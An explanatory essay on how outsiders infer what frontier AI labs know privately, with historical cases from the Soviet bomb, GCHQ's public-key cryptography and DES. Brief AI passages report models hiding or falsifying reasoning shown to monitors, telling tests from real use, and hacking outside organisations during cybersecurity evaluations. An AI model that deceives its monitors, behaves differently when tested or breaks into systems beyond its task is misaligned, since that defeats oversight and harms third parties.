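# How much outside researchers can reconstruct of what frontier AI labs know privately

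## What AI labs keep private and how outsiders can find out

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish a good deal, including research papers and safety assessments, and sell access to many of their models. They also hold private knowledge, which means technical facts that an organisation knows but has not published about results, methods, quantities, capabilities and risks. Academics, journalists, officials and rival companies try to work out parts of it from outside. Governments and manufacturers kept technical secrets long before AI companies existed, and historians can now compare what insiders knew about some of those secrets with what outsiders had worked out at the time.

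In late 2026 the most conspicuous things the labs kept private were unreleased models. A year earlier, Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* had described the same pattern, noting that OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 but kept back another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. By November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to at least two dozen sources for *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). Mills also reported safety findings, including that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Labs also keep most details of their training methods private and seldom publish the size of a leading model or the computing power used to train it.

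Outsiders start from what is public. Benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, let anyone with access to a model compare it with others. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that models can be compared even if they haven't been run on the same tests. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download and inspect. With a closed model, outsiders see only what the product returns. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by their top speed, the length of the training run, and the fraction of top speed the chips actually reach.

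### Five kinds of private knowledge

The simplest thing a lab can know privately is that something is possible. In 2025 OpenAI's staff knew before anyone outside that one of their models could reach gold-medal standard in mathematics. A rival who learns this, even without learning the method, knows that the search is worth funding. The Soviet atomic bomb project gives some idea of how much such knowledge can matter. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian David Holloway recalls that in May 1945 the project's leaders, who already had extensive intelligence from Britain and America, asked for about 400 more people for their main laboratory. After Hiroshima Stalin turned the project into a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people. Stalin also expected the Americans to use the bomb for political pressure, so the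 increase doesn't cleanly measure the effect of learning that a bomb worked. But Soviet physicists had thought a bomb feasible for years, and that belief alone had not produced a project on this scale.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A lab may describe such a technique in outline but keep private the details outsiders would need to carry it out, such as which tasks and rewards it used, and in what order. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) give a legal example of how much documentation can fail to disclose. The documentation for FST, a program for interpreting DNA evidence, did not indicate that the code left out certain weakly informative positions in the genome,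 an omission that turned out to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Auditors found this by reading the source code, which they had only because a court had ordered its release.

A rough estimate of a quantity, such as a model's parameter count, its training compute or the cost of a training run, can still be useful. An estimate within a factor of two may be good enough, whereas a training recipe may be useless if half of it is missing.

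Labs also have private knowledge of what particular models can do. In March 2026, when Anthropic had not yet released its Mythos model, NDTV cited an Axios report that the company had privately warned government officials about the model over concerns about large-scale cyberattacks. Outsiders can't test a model before its release. The company's own knowledge may also be incomplete. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after deployment.

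Labs also have private knowledge of risks and failures, but only of those their staff have found in the company's records. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that on July 30, 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the incidents, the earliest from April, by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. OpenAI's disclosure of a similar break-in just over a week earlier had prompted the search, according to the timeline in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic had therefore held records of the earliest break-in for about three months without knowing what they contained. A later article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that staff at both companies had at first missed what their models were doing.

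### Working it out and being told

Outside reconstruction means arriving at private knowledge without being told it. It takes three forms.

Rediscovery is reaching the same result or method independently, from public knowledge and one's own work. Holloway gives an example. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated in a secret memorandum that a bomb would need kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not tons. Within about a year Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, in the Soviet Union, put the figure at ten kilograms. Both pairs built on a paper that Peierls had published openly, after wondering whether he should. Rediscovery is faster when more of the groundwork has been published.

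Reverse engineering means working out how someone made a product by studying the product or its outputs. The method is limited because many different systems can produce the same outputs, a problem Cen and colleagues encounter repeatedly in disputes over automated decisions. An outsider who builds a system that behaves like the original has found one way to make it, which may or may not be the way the lab used.

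Estimation means inferring a hidden quantity from indirect evidence such as chips, prices, spending or behaviour. For example, someone who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long a training run lasted can calculate an upper limit on the training compute.

These routes can partly stand in for one another. Cen and colleagues argue that someone who cannot inspect a model's internals may get equivalent information by querying it heavily and studying user logs, given enough computing power. They find seven things unevenly spread between companies and challengers: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, compute and infrastructure. Outsiders have to supply the expertise, compute and infrastructure themselves, so a well-funded rival can reconstruct more than a university group can from the same public evidence.

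Outsiders can also be told what they want to know. Insiders leak, as they did to Mills. Companies disclose voluntarily, as Anthropic did in July 2026. Outsiders may also get privileged access, meaning permission to see non-public material, usually under conditions on what they may publish. One such outsider is the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier systems for the British government. In August 2026 it documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described these as part of a growing string of unsanctioned acts during cybersecurity evaluations. Courts and disclosure laws can compel an organisation to disclose information, though courts often decline to do so. Cen and colleagues surveyed 24 proceedings in which parties contested access to the source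 code of TrueAllele, another DNA program, and in 21 of them the court refused to order access.

Knowledge that someone was given can easily look like rediscovery. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, read translated intelligence reports that he could not show to most of his colleagues. They came to admire his scientific intuition, and some supposed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. According to Holloway, when the history came out around the end of the Soviet period, people who believed they had done the work themselves found it awkward to learn how much had come from spies. A count of Soviet rediscoveries made in 1980 would have been too high because it would have included some of this work.

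### Flerov's inference from silence

An outsider can sometimes learn from what an organisation stops publishing. The best-known case is Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who in 1940 had co-discovered spontaneous fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei without an outside trigger. During the war he served with a reconnaissance squadron and followed the uranium literature when he could. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he noticed that foreign journals, which had regularly carried articles on the subject before the war, no longer did. He concluded that the work had become a military secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to Kurchatov, to the government's science plenipotentiary Sergei Kaftanov and to Stalin.

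Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces physicists' deliberate silence about chain reactions to the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried in early 1939 to persuade colleagues in America, Britain and France to withhold their work on the subject. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and the self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year later. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, records that in April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American scientific journals, chiefly with uranium in mind. According to Weart, the results that physicists then kept to themselves included the finding that carbon would work as a reactor's moderator, which slows the neutrons, and the idea that reactors could produce plutonium.

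Flerov's inference had to contend with another explanation, that war disrupts research of every kind. TIME reported during the war that so little new non-secret work was coming in that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Fission papers would have declined somewhat even without a bomb project, but a complete stop in what had been one of the busiest subjects in physics was harder to explain that way. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he found nothing from England, the United States or Germany in two years, and deduced that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right about the British and the Americans. Germany had a uranium project, of perhaps a thousand people by an estimate Holloway cites, but essentially decided against building a bomb. Flerov could not tell a weapons programme from a much more modest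 one from the journals alone.

Flerov also did not learn any physics from the gap. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had already argued in February 1941, from recent and mostly foreign papers, that a chain reaction was possible in one type of uranium. Flerov added evidence that other governments took the possibility seriously enough to hide it. A Soviet agent supplied far more in October 1941 by passing on the report of the MAUD committee, the British group of physicists assessing the bomb. The report estimated that a bomb would require about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium and take two to three years.

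Flerov's inference was correct, but accounts differ on whether his letters changed anything. The Linda Hall Library says Stalin acted promptly on the letter he received. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Kaftanov remembered the letters as one of the essential factors in the Soviet decision, but he published that recollection in 1985. According to Holloway, the MAUD report lay unused, partly because the security chief Lavrentiy Beria suspected a trap. Then information about German work arrived from another source, the physicist Abram Ioffe drafted a directive, and Stalin signed it on September 28, 1942. Holloway's account is probably more reliable because it draws on documents that Russia has since declassified.

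Flerov's method would be harder to use on a frontier lab. He could compare the silence with a recent period of open publication. But AI companies routinely choose what to publish, and a missing paper may mean that an idea worked, that it failed or that nobody had time to write it up.

### Lag, and the question of who knew

Lag is the time between an organisation learning something privately and outsiders establishing it publicly. Its start and end can both be hard to date. In the Anthropic case, the lag starts with the review in July 2026, not the first break-in in April, so the company had probably known for days when it published, although the break-in was months old. The end is harder to date in the case of Zeldovich and Khariton, who quickly caught up with Birmingham by calculating the critical mass, but whose paper was kept out of print by the German invasion, so the public did not learn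 the result then.

Sometimes the owner of a secret publishes it before any outsider discovers it. American physicists withheld papers on the discovery of plutonium during World War II, and the *Physical Review* printed them in 1946, when, according to APS News (2024), the army wanted to relax its secrecy rules. In such cases, the delay before publication is only the minimum time outsiders would have needed to make the discovery on their own.

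Knowing a fact is also different from knowing that a particular organisation knows it. Zeldovich and Khariton calculated the approximate critical mass, but they could not learn from the calculation that anyone in Britain had it too. Flerov had good reason to think that foreign physicists knew something important, but he could not find out what it was. Similarly, a researcher who shows that a released AI model can break into computer networks has not shown that the company knew this before release. Showing that requires internal documents, logs or an account from someone who was there.

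### The selection problem

Outsiders' success rate is hard to measure because their guesses can be checked only against secrets that later came out. Suppose that labs hold a hundred secrets. Outsiders reconstruct twenty and get confirmation, the labs themselves reveal another twenty that outsiders had missed, and sixty stay hidden. A historian counting the known cases would find that outsiders had reconstructed half of the secrets, when they had actually reconstructed a fifth.

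Measured lags have the same bias, because a lag can be measured only once the secret is out. If a lab first learned something in 2024, any lag measured by the end of 2026 can be at most three years, even if the secret would eventually last much longer. Recent cases will therefore look quicker than older ones even if outside analysis has not improved.

Estimates of how much outsiders can reconstruct can also be too low, because they may miss correct guesses made years ago that were never confirmed. But overestimates seem more likely, because a secret that nobody suspects leaves no public trace, while an announced reconstruction does.

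The best remedy is an archive released in bulk, with successes and failures both included. Holloway wrote his history of the Soviet bomb from interviews with participants and published material, before most of the official papers came out. After seeing the later documents, he judged that they would change some details but not the fundamental story. Even archives are selective, though. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book on American nuclear secrecy the Los Angeles Review of Books discusses, points out that the gaps left by secrecy are intentional, and that someone may well have the missing information but have decided not to share it. No frontier lab has yet opened its files in bulk.

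## Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for almost 28 years. In the meantime, American academics made the same discovery and published it. GCHQ later released its papers with their original dates, so anyone can calculate how long after GCHQ the academics reached each idea.

### Delivering the key

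Until the 1970s the sender and the receiver of a coded message needed the same key, a secret number that controls how the message is scrambled and unscrambled, and somebody had to deliver it beforehand. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes dispatch riders carrying padlocked briefcases across the country for the banks, and an American government operation that moved tons of keys around the world every day. If every pair of users has its own key, 10 users need 45 keys and 1,000 users need 499,500. The alternative was a central office that shared one key with each user and issued fresh ones on request. This required fewer keys, but every user had to trust the office. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, used systems of this kind, according to a New York Times article reprinted in UC Irvine's *ICS 54* (2000).

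In 1969 the British military, which expected that every soldier would soon carry a radio, asked James Ellis to look into how to secure their communications. Ellis worked in CESG, the part of GCHQ that protected British communications. He writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he, like everyone else, had thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret. He changed his mind when he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report about disguising speech on a telephone line. The receiver adds random noise to the line to drown out the speaker for anyone listening in, then subtracts it. Only the receiver knows the noise, so the speaker needs no secret. Ellis concluded that a shared key was unnecessary if the receiver took part in the encryption.

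Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, showed that digital messages could in principle be encrypted securely without a secret key shared in advance. He treated a cipher machine as an enormous look-up table. The receiver picks a random number *k*, looks it up in a first table to get *x*, and sends *x* openly. The sender uses *x* and the message *p* to look up *z* in a second table, and sends *z* back. The receiver then uses *z* and *k* to look up *p* in a third table, constructed to match the other two. An eavesdropper may have all three tables, but their entries are in random order, so the only way to find the message without *k* is to search up to 2¹⁰⁰ entries if the numbers are 100 bits long.

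Nobody could build such tables, and Ellis stressed that he had proved only that a system could exist. His colleagues now knew that the idea was not inherently impossible, although an undiscovered theorem might still rule out a practical version. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) reports that GCHQ's chief mathematician had no objection in principle but couldn't think of an implementation. Several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful.

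### Cocks's scheme with small numbers

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 from Cambridge, where he had specialised in number theory. About six weeks later his mentor told him about Ellis's idea as a curiosity, and he recalled in Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999) that he solved it in no more than half an hour. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) sets out the method in little more than a page. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out their product N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder. The receiver can reverse this by using P and Q. An eavesdropper has to factor N, which Cocks estimated would take work of the order of the fourth root of N, which is enormous for large primes.

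RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published later, works the same way, except that the receiver chooses the exponent and announces it along with N. For example, if the primes are 3 and 11, N is 33. To send the message 4 with an RSA exponent of 3, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. With Cocks's exponent, 33, the sender computes 4³³, a twenty-digit number that also leaves a remainder of 31. In both cases, the receiver raises 31 to the power 7, gets 27,512,614,111, and divides by 33, which leaves the original message, 4.

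The two exponents give the same result because the remainders of successive powers repeat. After division by 3 they repeat every 2 steps, and after division by 11 every 10 steps (in each case one less than the prime). The exponents 33 and 3 differ by 30, which is a multiple of both 2 and 10, so 4³³ and 4³ leave the same remainder after division by 3, and likewise by 11. Each number from 0 to 32 has a different pair of these remainders, so 4³³ and 4³ must also leave the same remainder after division by 33. The same is true for every other message.

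The exponent 7 undoes the encryption for a similar reason. Raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 7 is the same as raising it to the power 21. Since 21 is 20 more than 1, and 20 is a multiple of both cycle lengths, 2 and 10, the result is the original message. To find the 7, one has to know the cycle lengths, and for that one has to know the primes, which anybody can work out for 33.

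Cocks's exponent matches 3 here only because the primes are so small. But it is always an exponent that RSA permits, so Ellis describes Cocks's method as a special case of RSA. Cocks also had the receiver decrypt separately for each prime, a shortcut that reduces computation and later became well known among RSA users.

Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, didn't believe it. He took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a flaw. He found none, but came up with a different method instead. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974), written up on 21 January, describes a version in which each party adds its own encryption to the message and later removes it, which requires three transmissions.

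That autumn Williamson thought of a simpler method. Both parties know a base *x* and a large modulus. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *x*ᵃ is divided by the modulus. The other picks *b* and sends the remainder of *x*ᵇ. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of *x*ᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper who sees both transmitted numbers would have to work out *a* from the remainder of *x*ᵃ, and Williamson knew no fast way to do that.

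### The same ideas in public

Ralph Merkle began working on the problem in 1974, as a student at Berkeley. Whitfield Diffie, who had been travelling around America talking about cryptography with anyone willing, heard about Merkle's work from another Berkeley student. He persuaded that student that it couldn't be done, then went back to thinking about it. Diffie had met Martin Hellman of Stanford in September 1974, and Merkle later joined them there. By January 1976, Diffie and Hellman were circulating a paper that proposed giving each user a public key for encryption and a private one for decryption, but it contained no working example. They presented it at a conference in June. In November they published "New Directions in Cryptography", with a key exchange that Ellis calls identical to Williamson's apart from a restriction to prime moduli. Hellman credits the mathematician John Gill with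 pointing him towards exponents. RSA appeared in an MIT memo in April 1977 and in a journal in February 1978. Merkle's own first method was also published in 1978.

| Idea | Inside GCHQ | In public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 | January 1976 (circulated); June 1976 (conference) | 6 years to 6 years 5 months |
| A working scheme based on factoring | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
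| Key exchange | Autumn 1974; written up 10 August 1976 | November 1976 | About 2 years; 3 months from the write-up |
| GCHQ had made these discoveries | From January 1970 | December 1997 | Almost 28 years |

Measuring to the journal article instead of the memo would add ten months to the RSA lag. Either way, outsiders were catching up. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's report to Cocks's note, whereas the public got from the January 1976 paper to RSA in 15 months. This comparison makes the outsiders look somewhat faster than they were, because Diffie had been thinking about the problem long before January 1976. But publishing the question brought it to people Diffie and Hellman had never worked with, and three of them answered it. The answer at GCHQ also came from a newcomer, who heard about the question only because his mentor thought it would amuse him.

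People at GCHQ did not see how close the outsiders were. Cocks reports that Ellis's reaction to the January paper was that they were where he had started in 1969. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history for the NSA's history centre, describes a classified paper of July 1976 in which Ellis judged that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to find the functions they needed. Diffie and Hellman had found those functions a month later.

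### What each side made of it

GCHQ discovered RSA first and the key exchange second, while the outside researchers discovered them in the opposite order. One likely reason is that Ellis had described a system for sending a message, with three machines in fixed roles, and Cocks looked for functions to fill those roles. Cocks calls this approach "tunnel vision" in his slides. Hellman was asking colleagues for any function that was easy to compute and hard to reverse, and exponents led to a shared key more directly than to an encrypted message.

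GCHQ wanted to cut the cost of supplying keys to the armed forces, while Diffie wanted people to be able to communicate without trusting anyone except each other. He believes he would never have made the discovery without an anti-authoritarian outlook. The Stanford group drew further motivation from the NSA's involvement in the Data Encryption Standard, a government cipher whose designers were also keeping secret an attack called differential cryptanalysis. Hellman recalls in an interview with Communications of the ACM that the cipher's announcement in 1975 suggested the value of trap-door ciphers, which only someone with a hidden piece of information can break.

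CESG considered using its discovery. Its engineers preferred Williamson's method but worried about authentication, or how each party could be sure who the other was. Cocks also says that 1970s technology was inadequate. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, was less pessimistic about the hardware. He estimated that agreeing on 1,600 bits of key would take about five minutes on a minicomputer, and thought special equipment could reach the speed of a telegraph. His main doubt was about the theory. He had no proof that the method was secure, hoped that someone who knew more number theory could choose suitable values, and regretted that he lacked the background to follow the open literature on computational complexity. Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, argues that an academic at the same point could have consulted the best people in the world. Williamson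 could ask Cocks, but was allowed to ask few others.

The clearest gap was digital signatures. In the example above, the holder of the private exponent 7 can sign the message 4 by raising it to the power 7 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Anyone can then raise 16 to the public power 3, divide by 33 and get 4 as the remainder, which shows that the signer knew the private exponent. Cocks's mathematics would have supported this in 1973, but outside researchers had the idea before GCHQ did. By Ellis's own account, Diffie and Hellman's January 1976 paper showed him how to solve the authentication problem.

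Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, says signatures didn't occur to the British researchers because they were working for armies, whose soldiers take keys from their superiors and seldom need to deal securely with strangers. This is plausible, but he is wrong to say that the British did not see their invention as a solution to the key management problem. Ellis's 1970 report begins with the burden of sending secret information by a separate route, and mentions setting keys remotely as a "very profitable use".

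After 1976 the subject grew almost entirely in public. Merkle and Hellman devised a public-key system based on the knapsack problem, and Shamir broke it. Ellis admits that GCHQ had not anticipated this kind of system. Academics developed formal proofs of security and a version of public-key cryptography based on elliptic curves, which needed much shorter transmissions. By the mid-1990s programmers had built public-key methods into e-mail and web browsers. Defence also benefited from the public research. Campbell reports that one of the leading American designers of equipment for verifying arms-control treaties first heard of digital signatures from *Scientific American*, and that by 1986 the RSA algorithm was running in monitoring boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

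Diffie went to Cheltenham in September 1982 to ask Ellis about the rumours. In Singh's account, Ellis said as Diffie was leaving that "you people did much more with it than we did." Diffie told the New York Times that Ellis had said something close to this within an hour of their meeting. Ellis's own classified memo, which Bomgardner summarises, does not include this admission. In the memo, Diffie suddenly asks Ellis how he came to invent non-secret encryption, and Ellis replies, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" The memo also describes Diffie as befuddled after three pints of strong cider. Ellis had an obvious reason to leave an indiscretion out of a report to his employers, so Diffie's version may well be right, but it depends on Diffie's memory. Whether or not Ellis said it, the remark is a fair judgement of what the two sides had achieved.

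### Doubts about the claim

When GCHQ put Ellis's history on its website in December 1997, some people doubted it. The agency was by then selling its expertise across the British government and wanted to be better known. The question of who came first also mattered financially, because the American patent on RSA still had almost three years to run. On a mailing list, Burnes (1997) agreed with another subscriber that secret documents were a bad basis for revoking patents, because a government could produce fake ones. GCHQ had also retyped the papers, and the list message *Pre-cursor to Non-Secret Encryption* reports that this added errors, such as exponents printed as ordinary letters. In 1999 Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this thoroughly unsatisfactory and asked for the originals.

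Later releases have largely answered her. A scan of Ellis's original *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* shows "SECRET" stamped on its pages. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ's director published two of the 1970 papers to accompany a speech at MIT. The NSA's records are better evidence, because another agency kept them. A memo that the NSA's Andrew Arenth wrote on 15 October 1976 assesses the damage from Diffie and Hellman's work and attributes the method based on logarithms to a top-secret paper Williamson had written in 1974. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) passes on the discovery that a secret 1986 NSA review cites all three Britons. The citation rules out the idea that GCHQ made Cocks up in 1997, but the review came nine years after RSA, so it doesn't settle when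 he wrote his note.

Some people have suspected that the secret leaked to Diffie. Schneier told Campbell he had heard many anecdotes of ideas passing between secret and public research in both directions. Singh calls the academic discovery wholly independent, and the sequence of papers supports him. Someone who had been given Cocks's scheme would hardly have published a paper with no scheme in it and then found the key exchange first. A hint that such a scheme existed would also have been valuable, and it would have left no trace in the papers. But Diffie at first argued that the problem had no solution, which one would not expect from someone who had been tipped off. Diffie is the source for that story, but not for Ellis's poor opinion of the Stanford group's prospects in July 1976, which suggests that GCHQ suspected no leak.

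### What outsiders could tell before 1997

The academics could not infer from their own success what GCHQ had done. Anyone could read how RSA worked from 1977, but studying it would not have revealed that a British civil servant had written it down in 1973. There was also no halt in publication to notice, as Flerov had noticed with uranium, because governments had classified most modern cryptography from the start. Hellman's colleagues thought of the whole field as "born classified". GCHQ also had no product in use that someone could have taken apart.

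Outsiders did have rumours. In the early 1980s the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, claimed in a speech that his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. The date was nearly right but the agency was apparently wrong, and Campbell suggests that Inman may have been badly briefed about British work. Nobody has substantiated an earlier American discovery, and Arenth's memo counts against one because it treats Williamson's paper as the origin of Williamson's method. Bellovin (1993), a cryptographer at Bell Labs, leaned towards an NSA discovery in the mid-1960s after hearing about a Kennedy-era memorandum on the control of nuclear weapons. But he acknowledged that Gus Simmons, an expert on such controls who knew the memorandum, had learned of public-key cryptography from a magazine column. When the British papers came out, Blaze (1997) remarked in *secret history of the development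 of PK crypto* that he had heard "spook-types" use the term "non-secret encryption" before.

A well-connected cryptographer could therefore have guessed by the 1980s that some Western agency had discovered public-key cryptography first. Identifying the agency, the date and the method required a source inside the agency. Even Diffie, who had tracked down James Ellis in Cheltenham, came away with nothing he could publish as proof.

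GCHQ's managers considered announcing the work in the mid-1980s, but dropped the plan when *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government. Ellis wrote his history in 1987, and CESG filed it away. CESG says in its introduction to the 1997 release, quoted in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Gutmann, 1997), that there had been no urgency to publish. A conference finally prompted the release. Cocks had solved an unclassified problem about RSA and was due to present the solution to cryptographers on 18 December 1997. If one of them had asked whether he had invented RSA, GCHQ's policy would have required him to deny it. Ellis had died on 25 November, about three weeks before the conference talk was due.

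## The secret attack that shaped the Data Encryption Standard

GCHQ's discovery left nothing in public for outsiders to examine. By contrast, the full algorithm for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the American government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data, was public from March 1975. IBM and the NSA kept only the reasons for its design secret, and outsiders could try to work those out by studying the algorithm.

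### A public cipher with private reasons

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could record the message that authorised a withdrawal and resend it repeatedly. IBM formed a team, which Coppersmith, one of its members, describes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). Meanwhile the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) was looking for a cipher for the whole government. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) records that NBS asked for candidates in May 1973, got few responses, and asked again in August 1974. IBM then submitted its algorithm, and NBS chose it in consultation with the NSA.

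DES encrypts 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key. It splits them into two halves and works on them in sixteen rounds. Each round combines one half with 48 bits of the key using exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The result passes through eight substitution tables, known as S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four. The round then shuffles the output and XORs it with the other half. Without the S-boxes, an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of linear equations and solve them for the key. The security of DES therefore depends heavily on the numbers in those tables, and IBM did not explain how it had chosen them.

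Whitfield Diffie heard in the autumn of 1974 that an IBM cipher was about to become the national standard. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls reasoning that the NSA would not want a standard it couldn't read, but would be greatly embarrassed if it endorsed a weak one and somebody noticed. When NBS published the proposal, he thought the NSA had solved this problem by combining a cipher that might be sound with a key just short enough to find by exhaustive search. Others suspected that the S-boxes contained a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the designers could use.

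Hellman, Diffie, Merkle and four colleagues finished a first attempt to break DES in September 1976. Coppersmith acknowledges that they worked out several of IBM's design rules from the tables alone. One rule known to outsiders is that changing a single input bit of an S-box always changes at least two output bits. Outsiders could see such patterns without knowing which attack, if any, the rules were meant to stop.

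They also knew that IBM was withholding information. That month, NBS held a workshop on the cipher's mathematics, which Branstad, Gait and Katzke wrote up. According to the Senate committee, the participants found the algorithm sound but complained that IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information, which the NSA had asked it not to discuss. That information could have been about either a strength or a weakness in the cipher.

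### Following a difference through the cipher

The sensitive information concerned a technique now known as differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in chosen bit positions, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. Heys's *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis* demonstrates the technique on a small cipher whose only S-box is the first row of the first S-box in DES. This row replaces each four-bit input with a four-bit output. The table lists every pair of inputs that differ in only the first, third and fourth bits (an XOR of 1011).

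| First input | Second input | First output | Second output | Output difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1011 | 1110 | 1100 | **0010** |
| 0001 | 1010 | 0100 | 0110 | **0010** |
| 0010 | 1001 | 1101 | 1010 | 0111 |
| 0011 | 1000 | 0001 | 0011 | **0010** |
| 0100 | 1111 | 0010 | 0111 | 0101 |
| 0101 | 1110 | 1111 | 0000 | 1111 |
| 0110 | 1101 | 1011 | 1001 | **0010** |
| 0111 | 1100 | 1000 | 0101 | 1101 |

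When two inputs differ by 1011, the output difference is 0010 for half of the pairs, even though sixteen differences are possible. An attacker who chooses such inputs can therefore predict 0010 and expect to be right half the time.

The attacker can make this bet without knowing the key, because the key doesn't change the difference between the two inputs. Suppose the cipher combines both inputs with the unknown key bits 0110 before they reach the S-box. The inputs 0000 and 1011 become 0110 and 1101, which still differ by 1011. Any other key would also flip the same bits in both inputs, so the difference would stay the same.

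The attacker then follows the difference from round to round. In Heys's four-round cipher, his example path passes through four S-boxes before the last round, with probabilities of 1/2, 3/8, 3/8 and 3/8. If these are independent, about one pair in 38 follows the whole path. To recover part of the key, the attacker tries all 256 possible values of eight key bits, using each to undo the last step of the encryption and counting how often the predicted difference appears. Wrong guesses mostly produce jumbled differences. When Heys tried this with 5,000 pairs, the right guess gave the predicted difference in 2.44% of them, close to the 2.64% he expected and more than any other guess.

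DES is far harder to attack this way. Each of its S-boxes has four rows like the one above, and across all four rows of the first S-box, the input difference from the table leads to 0010 in only 10 of 64 cases. Under one of the rules that Coppersmith lists, no output difference can follow from more than a quarter of the pairs with a given input difference. Other rules make a difference spread to more S-boxes in the neighbouring rounds, so the attacker has to guess more output differences correctly. The most promising remaining pattern involves three adjacent S-boxes in every second round and succeeds about once in 234 tries. It must succeed six times in a row over twelve rounds, which happens about once in 160 trillion tries.

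### The rediscovery

Bert den Boer used some of these ideas in 1988 to break a four-round version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, began work on the method the same year. At a conference in 1989, Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES without revealing how it worked. They presented the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1991) reports breaking eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer and up to fifteen rounds faster than by trying every key.

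Two years later, Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* gave the first published attack on all sixteen rounds that took less work than searching for the key. The attack needs 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or about 140 trillion. Nobody was likely to carry it out, because the attacker would have to get a machine that held the secret key to encrypt all of those messages, more than a quadrillion bytes, whereas a key search runs on the attacker's own computers.

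Biham and Shamir learned more about the cipher's designers by altering its S-boxes. Their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) reports that when the S-boxes were filled at random, about a million pairs of messages were enough to break the cipher in 97% of cases. Random S-boxes that kept one easily visible feature of the originals, that each row contains all sixteen values once, typically required between 2⁴³ and 2⁴⁷ pairs. The original S-boxes required about 2⁵⁷ pairs against the same type of attack, at least a thousand times as many. Designers who knew nothing about differential cryptanalysis would have been very lucky to choose S-boxes that good.

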